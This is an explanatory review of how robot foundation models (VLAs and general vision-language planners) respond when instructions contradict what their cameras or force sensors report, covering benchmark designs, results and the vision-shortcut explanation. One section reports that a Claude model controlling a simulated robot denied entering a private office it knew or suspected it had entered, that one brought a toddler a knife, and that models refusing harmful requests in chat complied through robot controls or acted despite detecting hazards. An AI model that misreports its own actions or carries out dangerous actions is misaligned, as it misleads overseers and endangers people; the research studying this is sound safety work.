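# Conflicts between language instructions and sensor readings in robot foundation models

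## What counts as a conflict between an instruction and a sensor reading?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on data from many tasks and often many kinds of robot, that can attempt a new task described in ordinary language. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in camera images, an instruction and often the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect images with text, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks.

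People sometimes give instructions that assume something the robot's cameras contradict. They might ask for the white bowl when every bowl on the table is black, or tell the robot to turn off a monitor that is already off. The system then has to decide whether the instruction or the camera input should govern the movement, or whether the robot should move at all. This is called arbitration, and in a VLA it is hard to identify where it happens.

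### How words become movement

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, is the easiest to follow, and *OpenVLA* (2024) describes it in detail. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A second, much smaller network converts those vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The instruction is split into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The language model processes the patches and words as one sequence, and its layers mix information between them. The model then outputs seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each number takes one of 256 values, which the developers represented by overwriting the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture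 and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

A policy is written π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of an action a given the robot's observation o and the instruction ℓ. OpenVLA learned its policy from 970,000 recorded demonstrations, through training that raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did next. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual training method for VLAs. The training objective has no term that measures whether ℓ is consistent with o. The demonstrations seldom teach this either, because a person who records "pick up the black bowl" normally has a black bowl to pick up. OpenVLA's training also scores only the action tokens, so it could not have rewarded a reply such as "there is no white bowl". The network can output a movement of nearly zero, so it could in principle stand still,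 but it would need to have learned to do that when the instruction doesn't match the scene.

Older robot designs had a stage where a program could check the instruction against what the sensors detected. Li and colleagues describe the traditional design as a stack of perception, planning and control. One program turns the camera image into a list of objects and positions, a planner looks for steps that lead from that list to the goal, and a controller turns the steps into motor commands. If someone asks for a white bowl and the list doesn't contain one, the program stops with an error that an engineer can read. This check is crude and exists only where somebody wrote it. It also stops the robot when the bowl is there but the detector has failed to recognise it. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names the brittleness of these pipelines as a reason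 the field moved to VLAs. The move made robots considerably more flexible, but it removed the explicit list of objects that a program could have compared with the instruction.

Several other models often used in tests of instruction conflicts differ mainly in where they combine their inputs. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained and much faster version of OpenVLA, joins the image patches (256 from each camera), the robot's joint readings and the words into a single sequence (Kim, Finn and Liang, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). π0, a model of 3.3 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence, also converts images, words and joint angles into one shared form, but a separate set of weights, the "action expert", produces the movements, 50 steps at a time (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). GR00T, NVIDIA's open model for humanoids and other robots, has two modules. According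 to *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language module processes the images and the instruction ten times a second, and an action module uses the result to produce movements at 120 a second. The robot's joint state enters only at the action module.

π0.5, the successor to π0, is the odd one out, because it puts something into words before it moves. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, split the policy in two:

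π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) turns the prompt, say "put away the dishes", into a subtask ℓ̂ such as "pick up the plate", and π(a | o, ℓ̂) produces the movement from the observation and the subtask alone. The design doesn't include a check of ℓ̂ against the scene, though an engineer could add one. The subtask is itself a prediction learned from labelled examples, and if the bowl in the scene isn't white, a request for the white bowl could still become "pick up the bowl", which leaves out the mismatch in colour.

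### Goals, premises and authority

The instruction "Put the wine bottle on the cabinet" sets a goal, a state the speaker wants to bring about. It also rests on the premises that there is a wine bottle and a cabinet, that the bottle is not already on the cabinet, and that the cabinet has room on top. The speaker may or may not be entitled to tell this robot what to do with the bottle.

A sensor reading can contradict only an instruction's premises, not its goal. If the camera shows the bottle on the table, that does not conflict with the goal of having it on the cabinet, because the instruction was given to change where the bottle is. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes this distinction for spatial phrases, which can express either a premise or a goal. In "pick up the bowl on the stove", the phrase "on the stove" describes where the bowl already is, and the scene can prove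 it false. In "put the bowl on the stove", the same phrase describes where the bowl should end up.

A person's authority to give an instruction is separate from the accuracy of any factual claims in it. The owner of a kitchen can decide where the kettle goes, and no sensor reading affects that right. But whether the kettle is empty doesn't depend on who owns the kitchen. The owner may well know better than the robot, having just poured the water out, but a visitor who watched has equally good evidence. A designer who assigns one level of trust to the whole instruction confuses authority with evidence. If that level is high, the robot acts on false premises, and if it is low, the robot starts second-guessing what people want.

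### Kinds of conflict

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) classifies instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, using photographs of real scenes. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with simulated scenes. In the table, the duck, monitor and keyboard examples come from the photographs, and the white bowl example comes from the simulation. The other two rows are illustrative examples.

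| Conflict | Instruction | What the sensors report |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object | "Give me the rubber duck" | No duck in view |
| Wrong attribute | "Pick up the white bowl" | Only black bowls |
| False spatial relation | "Pick up the bowl to the left of the plate" | The bowl is to the right of the plate |
| Goal already achieved | "Turn off the monitor" | The monitor is off |
| Physically impossible action | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | The keyboard is far too big |
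| Action that the scene makes dangerous | "Close the drawer" | A child's fingers are in the drawer |

Yeke and colleagues use the term "false premise" only for cases like the monitor. Others use it for any instruction whose premise the scene contradicts, and this broader meaning is more helpful.

Hou and colleagues' formal definition covers most of the table. It uses three sets of conditions: what the instruction requires and presupposes, the relevant facts of the starting scene, and the limits that physics and the objects impose. An instruction conflicts with the scene when no execution available to the robot from that scene can satisfy all three sets at once. The duck and keyboard cases meet this definition, but the drawer case does not, because the robot can close the drawer. Counting it as a conflict requires a fourth set, the things that must not happen, which somebody has to list in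 advance. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Yeke and colleagues include danger among their categories, so a model's score on the first five rows is weak evidence about the sixth. Mistakes in the sixth row also do the most harm, since, as Li and colleagues point out, no content filter can undo the damage after an industrial robot has disregarded a safety zone.

The boundaries between the other rows are not sharp. A missing white bowl is an absent object, but the black bowl gives the robot something to take instead, and a person at the table would probably reach for it, or hold it up and ask. Zhang and colleagues count a robot that completes the original task with the black bowl as a failure of grounding, meaning that the words did not constrain the movement. This is a fair test of whether language has any influence, but a less fair way to judge what a helpful robot should do.

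Conflicts involving spatial words are harder to classify. One of the four contradictions that Zhang and colleagues use swaps a preposition, so that "put the block on the table" becomes "put the block under the table". Under Hou and colleagues' distinction, this changes the goal but not the premises about the starting scene, so it counts as a conflict only because the new goal can't be achieved in the simulated scene. Two benchmarks that report on "spatial" conflicts can therefore measure different things.

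Some of the categories in Yeke and colleagues involve missing information rather than a conflict. For example, a robot may be asked for the speaker's favourite drink without knowing what it is, or asked whether an orange smells bad when the robot cannot smell. No sensor reading contradicts the speaker in these cases, though the robot should refrain from acting or answering here too.

Two other situations look more like conflicts than they are. The first is an instruction that contradicts itself, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it", another example from Yeke and colleagues. Hou and colleagues note that all the evidence for this type of contradiction is in the sentence, so a program could find it without a camera.

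The second look-alike is a valid but unusual instruction that the model ignores. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in familiar simulated scenes, on tasks that were possible there but that the models had rarely or never been trained to do in that setting, such as picking up an object that had previously only been part of the background. If the arm goes to its usual target anyway, the likely cause is a vision shortcut, a learned habit of choosing the action from the image alone. On video this can look exactly like a failure on a false premise, since the arm picks up its usual bowl in both cases. The robot should follow the unusual instruction, but it should not carry on as though nothing were wrong when given a false one.

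### The kettle

A person tells a robot to "put the empty kettle on the shelf". When the robot lifts the kettle, the force sensor in its wrist measures a load of 2.5 kilograms. The kettle should weigh about one kilogram when empty, so the reading suggests that it holds about a litre and a half of water, which conflicts with the word "empty" in the instruction.

The obvious explanation is that the speaker is mistaken because somebody has refilled the kettle since the speaker last looked. The sensor may also be at fault. Force sensors drift, and one that hasn't been reset since the last gripper change can add the same error to every load. Or the robot may have misinterpreted the instruction or the reading. There may be two kettles, and the speaker said "empty" to indicate which one. The robot may have the wrong empty weight for this kettle, in which case the speaker and the sensor are both right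 and don't conflict. A cable snagged on the handle would have the same effect, because the sensor would measure the pull correctly but the robot would attribute it to water.

The right action depends on which of these is true and on why the speaker said "empty". If the speaker was distinguishing one kettle from another, the robot should put this one down and take the other. If the speaker said it because the shelf is flimsy, the instruction no longer applies, since the kettle is full. If it was a passing remark, the robot can put the full kettle on the shelf as planned.

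The kettle is also harder than the bowl because the camera cannot see inside it, so the robot gets evidence only after it has begun to carry out the instruction. Even then, the reading may never reach the model. Xu and colleagues list joint torque and gripper force among the body readings that VLAs can use, but π0 takes joint angles, and the original OpenVLA takes a camera image and no body readings. Models like these would have no direct measure of the kettle's weight to compare with the word "empty". In a model built like GR00T N1, a force reading added to the robot's state would enter at the action module, after the vision-language module had processed the instruction.

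### LIBERO, where most of the tests take place

The benchmarks are designed to avoid this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues change a few words of the instruction and leave the simulated scene untouched. Hou and colleagues removed every case whose conflict they could not verify from what is observable in the task. In both benchmarks, the speaker is always wrong and the sensors are always right, which makes measurement clean but means that neither tests whether a model can work out which source to believe.

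Both start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with demonstrations that people recorded by steering the robot. *DIVA* (2026) counts 130 tasks, of which researchers usually use 40, in four suites of ten. Each suite comes with 500 demonstrations on a simulated Franka arm, according to Kim and colleagues. In LIBERO-Spatial, the task stays much the same, but the position that identifies the target changes. For example, there may be two identical bowls that can be told apart only by the objects near them. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and varies what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long uses tasks with several steps.

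How much the instruction matters in LIBERO depends heavily on the suite. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that one LIBERO-Goal scene supports ten goals, so the instruction is the only cue to the task, whereas each LIBERO-Object task pairs its target with its own set of distractors. A network that has learned which objects appear together could identify the LIBERO-Object task from the image alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) adds that LIBERO's instructions are short and follow templates, and that the constrained layouts may make up for unclear wording. LIBERO results may therefore understate how sensitive the same models are to language when the image reveals less about the task.

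## What do robot models do when the instruction contradicts the scene?

In LIBERO, robot models mostly carry on with the task they learned in training. Zhang and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on 30 tasks from the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. Their benchmark, ICBench, rewrites the instruction in one of four ways. It gives a false colour to the object to pick up (the white bowl), gives a false colour to the destination (a black plate, when no plate is black), does both at once, or swaps the preposition. Each model attempted every version of every task 50 times.

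Zhang and colleagues measure the influence of language by subtraction:

grounding score = success rate with the normal instruction − success rate with the contradictory instruction

In both terms of the score, "success" means completing the original task. A model whose movements depended on every word would never complete that task when the instruction contradicted the scene, so its score would equal its normal success rate, which is close to 100. A model that ignored the words would score about zero.

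The grounding scores were close to zero. In the Spatial suite, π0.5 completed the task in 97.4% of runs with the normal instruction and in 96.2% to 97.8% with the contradictory ones. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better when both colours in the instruction were wrong (99.8%) than when the instruction was right (98.4%). Each percentage is based on 500 runs, so differences of less than about two points could be due to chance. Across all suites and contradictions, the grounding score averaged 7.0 points for π0, 3.5 for π0.5 and 1.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. The highest single score was 19.4, for π0 in the Goal suite with a swapped preposition, where the arm still completed the original task in 76.4% of runs.

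In the Goal suite, π0.5 completed the right goal in 93.8% of runs even when the instruction gave the wrong colour for the object. The suite has ten goals in one scene, so a model that ignored the instruction entirely would usually pursue the wrong one. π0.5 must have used some of the words, probably the nouns and verbs, while the adjective made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues call this "linguistic blindness", which overstates what happened in this suite. Normal tests can easily miss the fault. In a scene with two identical black bowls, the word "black" doesn't help a model find the right one, so a model can disregard it and still score 97%.

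The grounding score also has a weakness, because it counts every failure as a sign that language mattered. If an odd word disrupts the model and the arm drops the bowl, the score goes up. A small test on a real Franka arm illustrates the problem. π0 frequently placed a blue cube in an open drawer, as the task required, even when the instruction contradicted the scene, though Zhang and colleagues give no counts. When they adjusted the network's attention to fix this, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing, and they count both as correct responses. Hovering might pass for a refusal, but closing the gripper on nothing is still an attempted action.

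### Failing a task is not refusing it

Hou and colleagues designed ConflictVLA-Bench to separate the two. They wrote 1,413 contradictory versions of 40 LIBERO tasks, which fall into four families: instructions that contradict themselves, absent objects, false spatial relations and physically impossible actions. Some versions contain a single contradiction in a one-step task, while others spread several over a longer sequence. Each version appears with and without an added warning to check the premises, which makes 2,826 conflict tasks. Each model attempted every task from five starting states, for a total of over 14,000 runs.

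Every conflict run has a matching control run, in which the same model attempts the original task from the same starting state with a valid instruction. If a model can't stack the bowls when the instruction is valid, its failure to stack them under a contradictory one isn't evidence of how it handles language. The evaluator can compare the arm's path in the two runs as well as their outcomes.

Hou and colleagues use three measures of movement:

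- **Target approach** compares how far the gripper closed in on the original task's object in the two runs. If it gets 30 centimetres closer in the valid run and 27 in the conflict run, the ratio is 0.9. The measure has a ceiling of 1.
- **Trajectory similarity** compares the gripper's two paths. A procedure called dynamic time warping first matches up points along them, so that a difference in speed alone doesn't count. If the average gap between matched points is g, the similarity is exp(−g / 10 cm). Identical paths score 1, and paths 10 centimetres apart score 0.37.
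- **Action suppression** is the proportion by which the average movement command shrank relative to the valid run. An arm that stood still would score 1, and one that moved as vigorously as usual would score 0.

The table gives the results without the added warning, as percentages. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Hou and colleagues classify VLA-JEPA and UniVLA as models built around a learned prediction of how a scene will change.

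| Model | Success, valid instruction | Original task completed under conflict | Target approach | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 6.7 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 86.9 | 8.0 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 85.2 | 10.2 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 6.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 86.9 | 10.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 13.2 |
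| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 9.5 |

All eight models completed the original task less often when the instruction contradicted the scene. The drops are larger than in ICBench, probably because these instructions differ more from the training sentences. Hou and colleagues replace whole nouns and combine contradictions, while Zhang and colleagues change a word or two.

OpenVLA shows why the second column can be misleading. Its completion rate fell by 56.2 points, which would make it by far the best-grounded model in the table on ICBench's scale. But its gripper still covered about three quarters of the usual distance to the original object, and its movements were only about a quarter smaller than normal. It also performed worst on valid instructions, and a model that barely manages a task is more likely to fail when the prompt contains something unfamiliar.

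Hou and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which the model completed the valid run and failed the conflict run. These made up 23.0% of π0.5's valid successes and 76.7% of OpenVLA's. In these failures, average target approach still ranged from 58.6% to 74.1% across the models, and action suppression from 13.3% to 37.0%. They call this pattern "Failed Persistence", in which the robot keeps behaving as if it were trying to do the original task but doesn't finish it. For example, π0-FAST failed half of the conflict tasks whose valid versions it could do, and in those failures its gripper covered 74.1% of the usual distance on average.

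The failures varied widely around these averages. For every model, at least a quarter of these failures had a target approach of about 90% or more, so the arm was almost certainly pursuing the original object. In others, the arm stayed well away from that object. It may have stopped, wandered, or gone after something else that the new wording suggested, but the approach measure doesn't distinguish between these behaviors.

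Early trajectory similarity is weaker evidence for Failed Persistence than it looks, because both runs start from the same position and it covers only the first 20 actions, in which an arm doesn't get far. Hou and colleagues stress that it averages above 0.65 for every model, even among the failures. Suppose the arm moves steadily through five centimetres in the valid run. An arm that refused from the outset and never moved would be 2.5 centimetres away on average, and would still score at least 0.78. Comparing two different valid tasks from the same starting position would show how much similarity comes from the shared start and short window alone, but Hou and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The case for Failed Persistence therefore rests mainly on target approach and action suppression, which do distinguish a stationary arm from a moving one.

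How often the models completed the original task depended considerably on the kind of contradiction. On average, the eight models completed it in 69.9% of runs when the instruction contradicted itself, 64.3% when an object was missing, and roughly half when the instruction contained a false spatial relation or an impossible action. Self-contradiction barely affected π0.5, which completed the original task in 93.8% of runs, against 95.0% with the matching valid instructions, but its rate was only 59.0% when the request was impossible. The order of the four kinds varied from model to model. Action suppression hardly varied, averaging between 10.6% and 12.7% for all four kinds, so the arms didn't slow down more on the contradictions that made them fail more often.

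### Telling the model to check first

A simple remedy would be to tell the model to check whether the task's premises are true and not to act if they aren't. Hou and colleagues put a sentence with this request before the instruction in the valid tasks and in half of the conflict tasks.

The warning sentence didn't work. Target approach fell in only four of the eight models, and action suppression rose in only four. No model changed as intended on every measure of movement. The sentence mostly harmed OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Their completion of the original task under conflict fell by 5.4 and 20.8 points respectively, which would be an improvement by itself, but their success on valid tasks fell by 20.2 and 38.8 points, and π0-FAST completed fewer than half of the valid tasks.

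No reported training data for these models includes a demonstration that begins with such a warning, so the added sentence is probably just unfamiliar text to them. The warning contains no contradiction, yet it severely reduced two models' performance on valid tasks. A lower success rate on unusually worded instructions elsewhere in the benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model has detected a conflict.

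### Models that can answer back

Unlike the VLAs in these tests, a general-purpose vision-language model can report that the bowl is missing. Engineers use such models to write plans for robots, and increasingly to control them directly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites recent work in which OpenAI's Astra outperformed the best VLAs at manipulation. If general models are taking over this work, how they handle bad instructions matters at least as much as how π0.5 does.

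Yeke and colleagues tested six robot models as planners. They took 1,250 still images from five robotics datasets and generated 6,069 instructions that the robot should decline or question. In each trial, the model was given one image and one instruction and wrote what it would do. GPT-5.4 Mini then judged whether the reply was a plan or an abstention. On a sample of 200 replies, its judgements matched human annotators' 97.5% of the time.

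The models usually wrote a plan instead of abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 26.4%, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, on 16.5%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Of all the categories, the models abstained most often when an object was absent (41.3% on average), but the rates ranged from 10.4% for GPT-5.4 to 75.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the goal was already achieved, as with the monitor that is already off, no model abstained more than 28.5% of the time.

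When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, its most common error was picking one of several plausible targets without asking, which it did in 964 replies. In another 430, it described a target that wasn't in the image. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini abstain less often, on 9.8% of the instructions at the highest setting compared with 14.2% with reasoning switched off. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model with more room to reason finds more workarounds.

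The low rates partly reflect the prompt. Yeke and colleagues instructed the models to respond with what they would do to complete the task and to be "action-oriented", without mentioning that they could decline. When the researchers added a policy permitting abstention, the rate on a subset of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A written warning therefore greatly changed these models' behaviour, though it achieved nothing useful with the VLAs. General models are trained on a lot of text in which people object to requests, so presumably they could already object and the original prompt discouraged it.

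The main test can't show how much of that gain comes from better judgement, because every instruction in it called for abstention and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues report no matching test on sensible instructions, and the case of π0-FAST shows why one is needed. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of their templates produces "pick up the red bowl" for a scene with two red bowls, and if nothing else distinguishes the bowls, most people would take the nearer one.

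Bhamidipaty and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, tested five current Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both as text-based hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they behaved much worse when controlling the robot and often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, when it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often such things would happen in a home.

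As the office case shows, having the robot explain itself may not settle a conflict, because its report of what it did can also be false.

Two other studies from the autumn of 2026 found a similar gap with different tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave seven models harmful requests in text and through a robot's controls, and found that refusals in chat did not carry over to the controls. *SayDo* (2026) compared text-only and embodied versions of the same tasks and found large differences between the two in how often open-weight models acted unsafely. Both studies tested danger and misuse rather than false premises, so they provide little evidence about how models handle instructions that contradict the scene. They do give a buyer reason to doubt that a planner with a good score on still images will also hold back when it controls the arm.

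The two papers also disagree about the cause. Bhamidipaty and colleagues emphasise models that misread the scene, whereas *SayDo* reports that models mostly detect the hazard and act anyway. Both explanations could be correct for their own scenarios. A model that misreads the scene needs better perception, while one that detects the hazard and acts anyway needs something to block the action. *SayDo* suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement.

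### Repair or blindness?

Choosing the black bowl is arguably not a failure, because people often misspeak and listeners work out what they meant. If someone asks for the white bowl and every bowl on the table is black, they probably misspoke, and bringing a black one does little harm even if they didn't. By this standard, many of ICBench's colour cases ended well.

The objection is largely right as a judgement on those outcomes, but it fits the data poorly as an explanation of what the models are doing. Someone who mentally corrects a mistaken request should become less willing to do so as the errors add up, since two wrong colours in one short request suggest that the speaker has a different table in mind. In ICBench, a second wrong colour made no consistent difference. In six of the nine combinations of model and suite, the original task succeeded more often with two wrong colours than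 with only the object's colour wrong. Results for wrong prepositions also count against the explanation. A person who asks for something "under the cabinet" probably doesn't mean "on the cabinet", yet π0.5 completed the original Spatial tasks in 97.6% of runs when the preposition was wrong.

Completion falls further in ConflictVLA-Bench, where the contradictions are bigger. This could mean that the models respond to the size of the error, which would support the repair explanation. Unfamiliar wording could also account for the pattern, because the premise-checking sentence lowered completion even on tasks with nothing wrong with them.

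Putting a white bowl on the table next to the black one and repeating the request would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that corrects mistakes in the instruction should take the white bowl when it is there and the black one only when it isn't, while a model that doesn't respond to the colour will take the black bowl both times. The white bowl's position would have to vary so that the arm couldn't reach it by repeating a learned movement, and the model would need to have shown elsewhere that it can tell white from black. ICBench doesn't allow this comparison because it holds the scene fixed by design. LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' set of valid but unusual requests, comes closer because its requests contain no mistakes to correct.

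Researchers could also vary the adjective in the instruction. If "the white bowl", "the bowl" and "the blicket bowl" all produce the same movement, the model has probably not detected a contradiction to resolve. They could also vary how much harm a wrong guess would do. If the black bowl holds peanuts and the speaker has said they are allergic, a robot that was inferring what the speaker meant should hesitate, whereas one following a habit would not.

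Finding out which of these outcomes are acceptable requires asking people. Hou and colleagues checked that each conflict was real, but not what the speaker would want the robot to do about it. If a few hundred people chose between "bring the black one", "ask me" and "do nothing" for each instruction, a designer could make use of the 77.2% completion rate. Without such data, the rate measures how little the words altered the movement, and only loosely measures error.

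A robot may bring the black bowl because it understood the request or out of habit. The difference matters even when the outcome is the same, because only a robot that understood the request can be expected to behave sensibly with the peanuts.

### What the simulator leaves out

Both VLA benchmarks use versions of the models adapted to LIBERO. A model trained on 50 examples of one movement in one scene could easily learn to repeat that movement regardless of the instruction. A model trained on more varied data might follow the instruction more often, or it might learn more habits of this kind. These results don't show which is true, and they shouldn't be read as rates for π0.5 in an unfamiliar kitchen.

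LIBERO also makes stopping look easier than it is. Its sensors are never wrong, so a robot that stopped at every mismatch would get a perfect score on the conflict tasks. Real cameras record colours inaccurately under warm light and lose objects behind other objects. A robot that stopped whenever the camera reading didn't match the instruction would therefore stop for many correct instructions. Hou and colleagues check that valid tasks still work, which catches some overcaution, but their valid tasks don't include a faulty reading.

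Some omissions in the tests make the robots look worse than they would be in practice. A person standing at the table would see the arm heading for the black bowl and say something, whereas a simulated run continues until it succeeds or times out. The tests also don't measure whether a robot would recover once corrected.

Neither benchmark covers the cases with the most at stake. None of the tasks depends on weight, heat or resistance, so neither benchmark includes a case like the kettle that turns out to be full, and no one can be hurt when a simulated arm carries on. The only hardware evidence on false premises is one cube task, reported without counts. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* has a better design because it uses the same tasks in text, in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot, and six of its models ran on both the simulated and the real arms. It tests harmful requests,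 but the white bowl case could be tested in the same three stages.

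## Why does the camera image often override the instruction, and can that be corrected?

In much of the data used to train robot models, the camera image alone is enough to identify the task. People usually record demonstrations by repeating one task in one fixed scene, so a model can infer the instruction "open the cabinet" just from an image of the cabinet. Training then does little to teach it what the words mean. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, and Fang and colleagues both explain the vision shortcut this way, starting from Bayes' rule.

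### One scene with one task, then with ten

Bayes' rule splits the policy into parts:

π(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o) · p(ℓ | a, o) / p(ℓ | o)

Here o is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. The term p(a | o) is the probability of the movement given the scene alone. The term p(ℓ | a, o) is the probability that the instruction was ℓ, given that the demonstrator made movement a in this scene. The denominator, p(ℓ | o), is the probability of the instruction given the scene alone. It is the same for every movement, so the policy is proportional to p(a | o) · p(ℓ | a, o).

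If a training scene always comes with the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", the camera image o determines the instruction ℓ, so p(ℓ | o) = 1. Also knowing the robot's action a doesn't change this, so p(ℓ | a, o) = 1. By Bayes' rule, the policy p(a | o, ℓ) then reduces to p(a | o), which doesn't depend on the instruction.

Now suppose the same scene appears equally often with ten tasks, each beginning with a different movement. Given only the scene, each movement has a probability of 0.1, and so does the instruction for the third task. Given the third movement as well, that instruction has a probability of 1, because only the third task begins that way. When the policy receives that instruction, it therefore gives the third movement a probability of 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1 and every other movement zero. A model that ignores the instruction would be right only a tenth of the time.

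Lian and colleagues express the same point as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known, and I(ℓ; a | o) is the information the instruction adds about the movement beyond what is in the image. The first is an upper limit on the second. This limit is zero when each scene has only one task, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, when each scene has ten equally likely tasks.

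The same argument applies to single words, such as the name of a colour that every bowl in the scene shares, and would explain why π0.5 ignored false colours in ICBench.

When each scene has only one task, a model that ignores the words and a model that obeys them make identical predictions on all the training data, so they have the same training loss. Which one emerges depends on other things, such as what the network could do before training. Lian and colleagues' conclusion that the limit prevents a model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the image already captures is therefore too strong. The formula is also undefined for false-premise instructions. If nobody ever asked for a white bowl in this scene, p(ℓ | a, o) and p(ℓ | o) are both zero, so their ratio is 0/0.

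### How far a model gets on images alone

Lian and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, the image-only model succeeded in 44.6% of runs and the model trained with instructions in 47.8%. Each figure comes from 1,200 runs, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap was larger on the four tasks that start from a plate, where the image-only model succeeded in 42.0% of runs and the other model in 58.5%, so the instruction probably helped there.

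They repeated the comparison on LIBERO. In a related test, Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions and removed the instruction at test time. The table shows the success rates from both tests, in percent.

| LIBERO suite | Lian and colleagues: trained with instructions | Lian and colleagues: trained on images only | Fang and colleagues: OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | Fang and colleagues: π0.5, instruction removed |
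|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 |

The image-only model's results show that the picture alone is sufficient in three of the suites. The last two columns show how much models with access to the instructions still came to depend on the picture. In the Goal suite, where one scene supports ten tasks, all three image-only figures are close to the 10% expected from the worked example. π0.5's score drops much more than OpenVLA-OFT's in the Object suite, but some of that drop may be because an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input.

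The evidence from more varied data is weaker than Lian and colleagues suggest. They trained on two large collections of real-robot recordings, and the error in predicted movements was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these figures comparable, but the first is over 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real-robot setups, the image-only model scored close to zero, while the normal model scored 55.2%. If the image had made the instruction redundant, the two should have scored about the same. The shortcut is well established for narrow training sets, but it seems to matter less when the data are more varied.

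### When the words and the scene point to different tasks

Psychologists study perception by giving people two conflicting cues and seeing which one their answers follow. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* applies this method to robot policies, in 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. The arm started in the scene for one LIBERO task but received the instruction for another task that was possible there. A program recorded which task the arm completed first.

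In the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 97% of these episodes. In the Object suite, where the layout alone identifies the usual task, it completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% and the usual task in 97 to 100%. A single model trained on all four suites completed the instructed task in 98% of the Goal episodes and 0% of the Object episodes, so whether the same network follows an instruction can depend on the scene. When the instruction was gibberish in the Goal suite, the arm defaulted to either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it.

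π0.5 also obeyed 97% of the time in the Goal suite. In the Object suite it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. This fits the idea that the training loss leaves the matter open when the image predicts the task, and that different models settle it differently.

The same study tested more directly whether a model ignores instructions when the image predicts the task. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a small coloured square in the corner of every training image, one colour per task. The model still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for a control without squares. The researchers' explanation is that OpenVLA could already use instructions before this training, so the square added nothing. Evidently, a model doesn't learn to ignore instructions just because the image provides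 the same information. The image also has to be the easier cue to learn. The link between this redundancy and ignoring instructions also rests on a comparison of only three suites.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, reversed the design by keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a small model on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left, and measured how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction. Guessing would be right in 50 of 100 cases. The model was right in 98 with the matching image, 66 with an unrelated image from the same scene, 63 without an image, and 35 with an image from a movement in the opposite direction.

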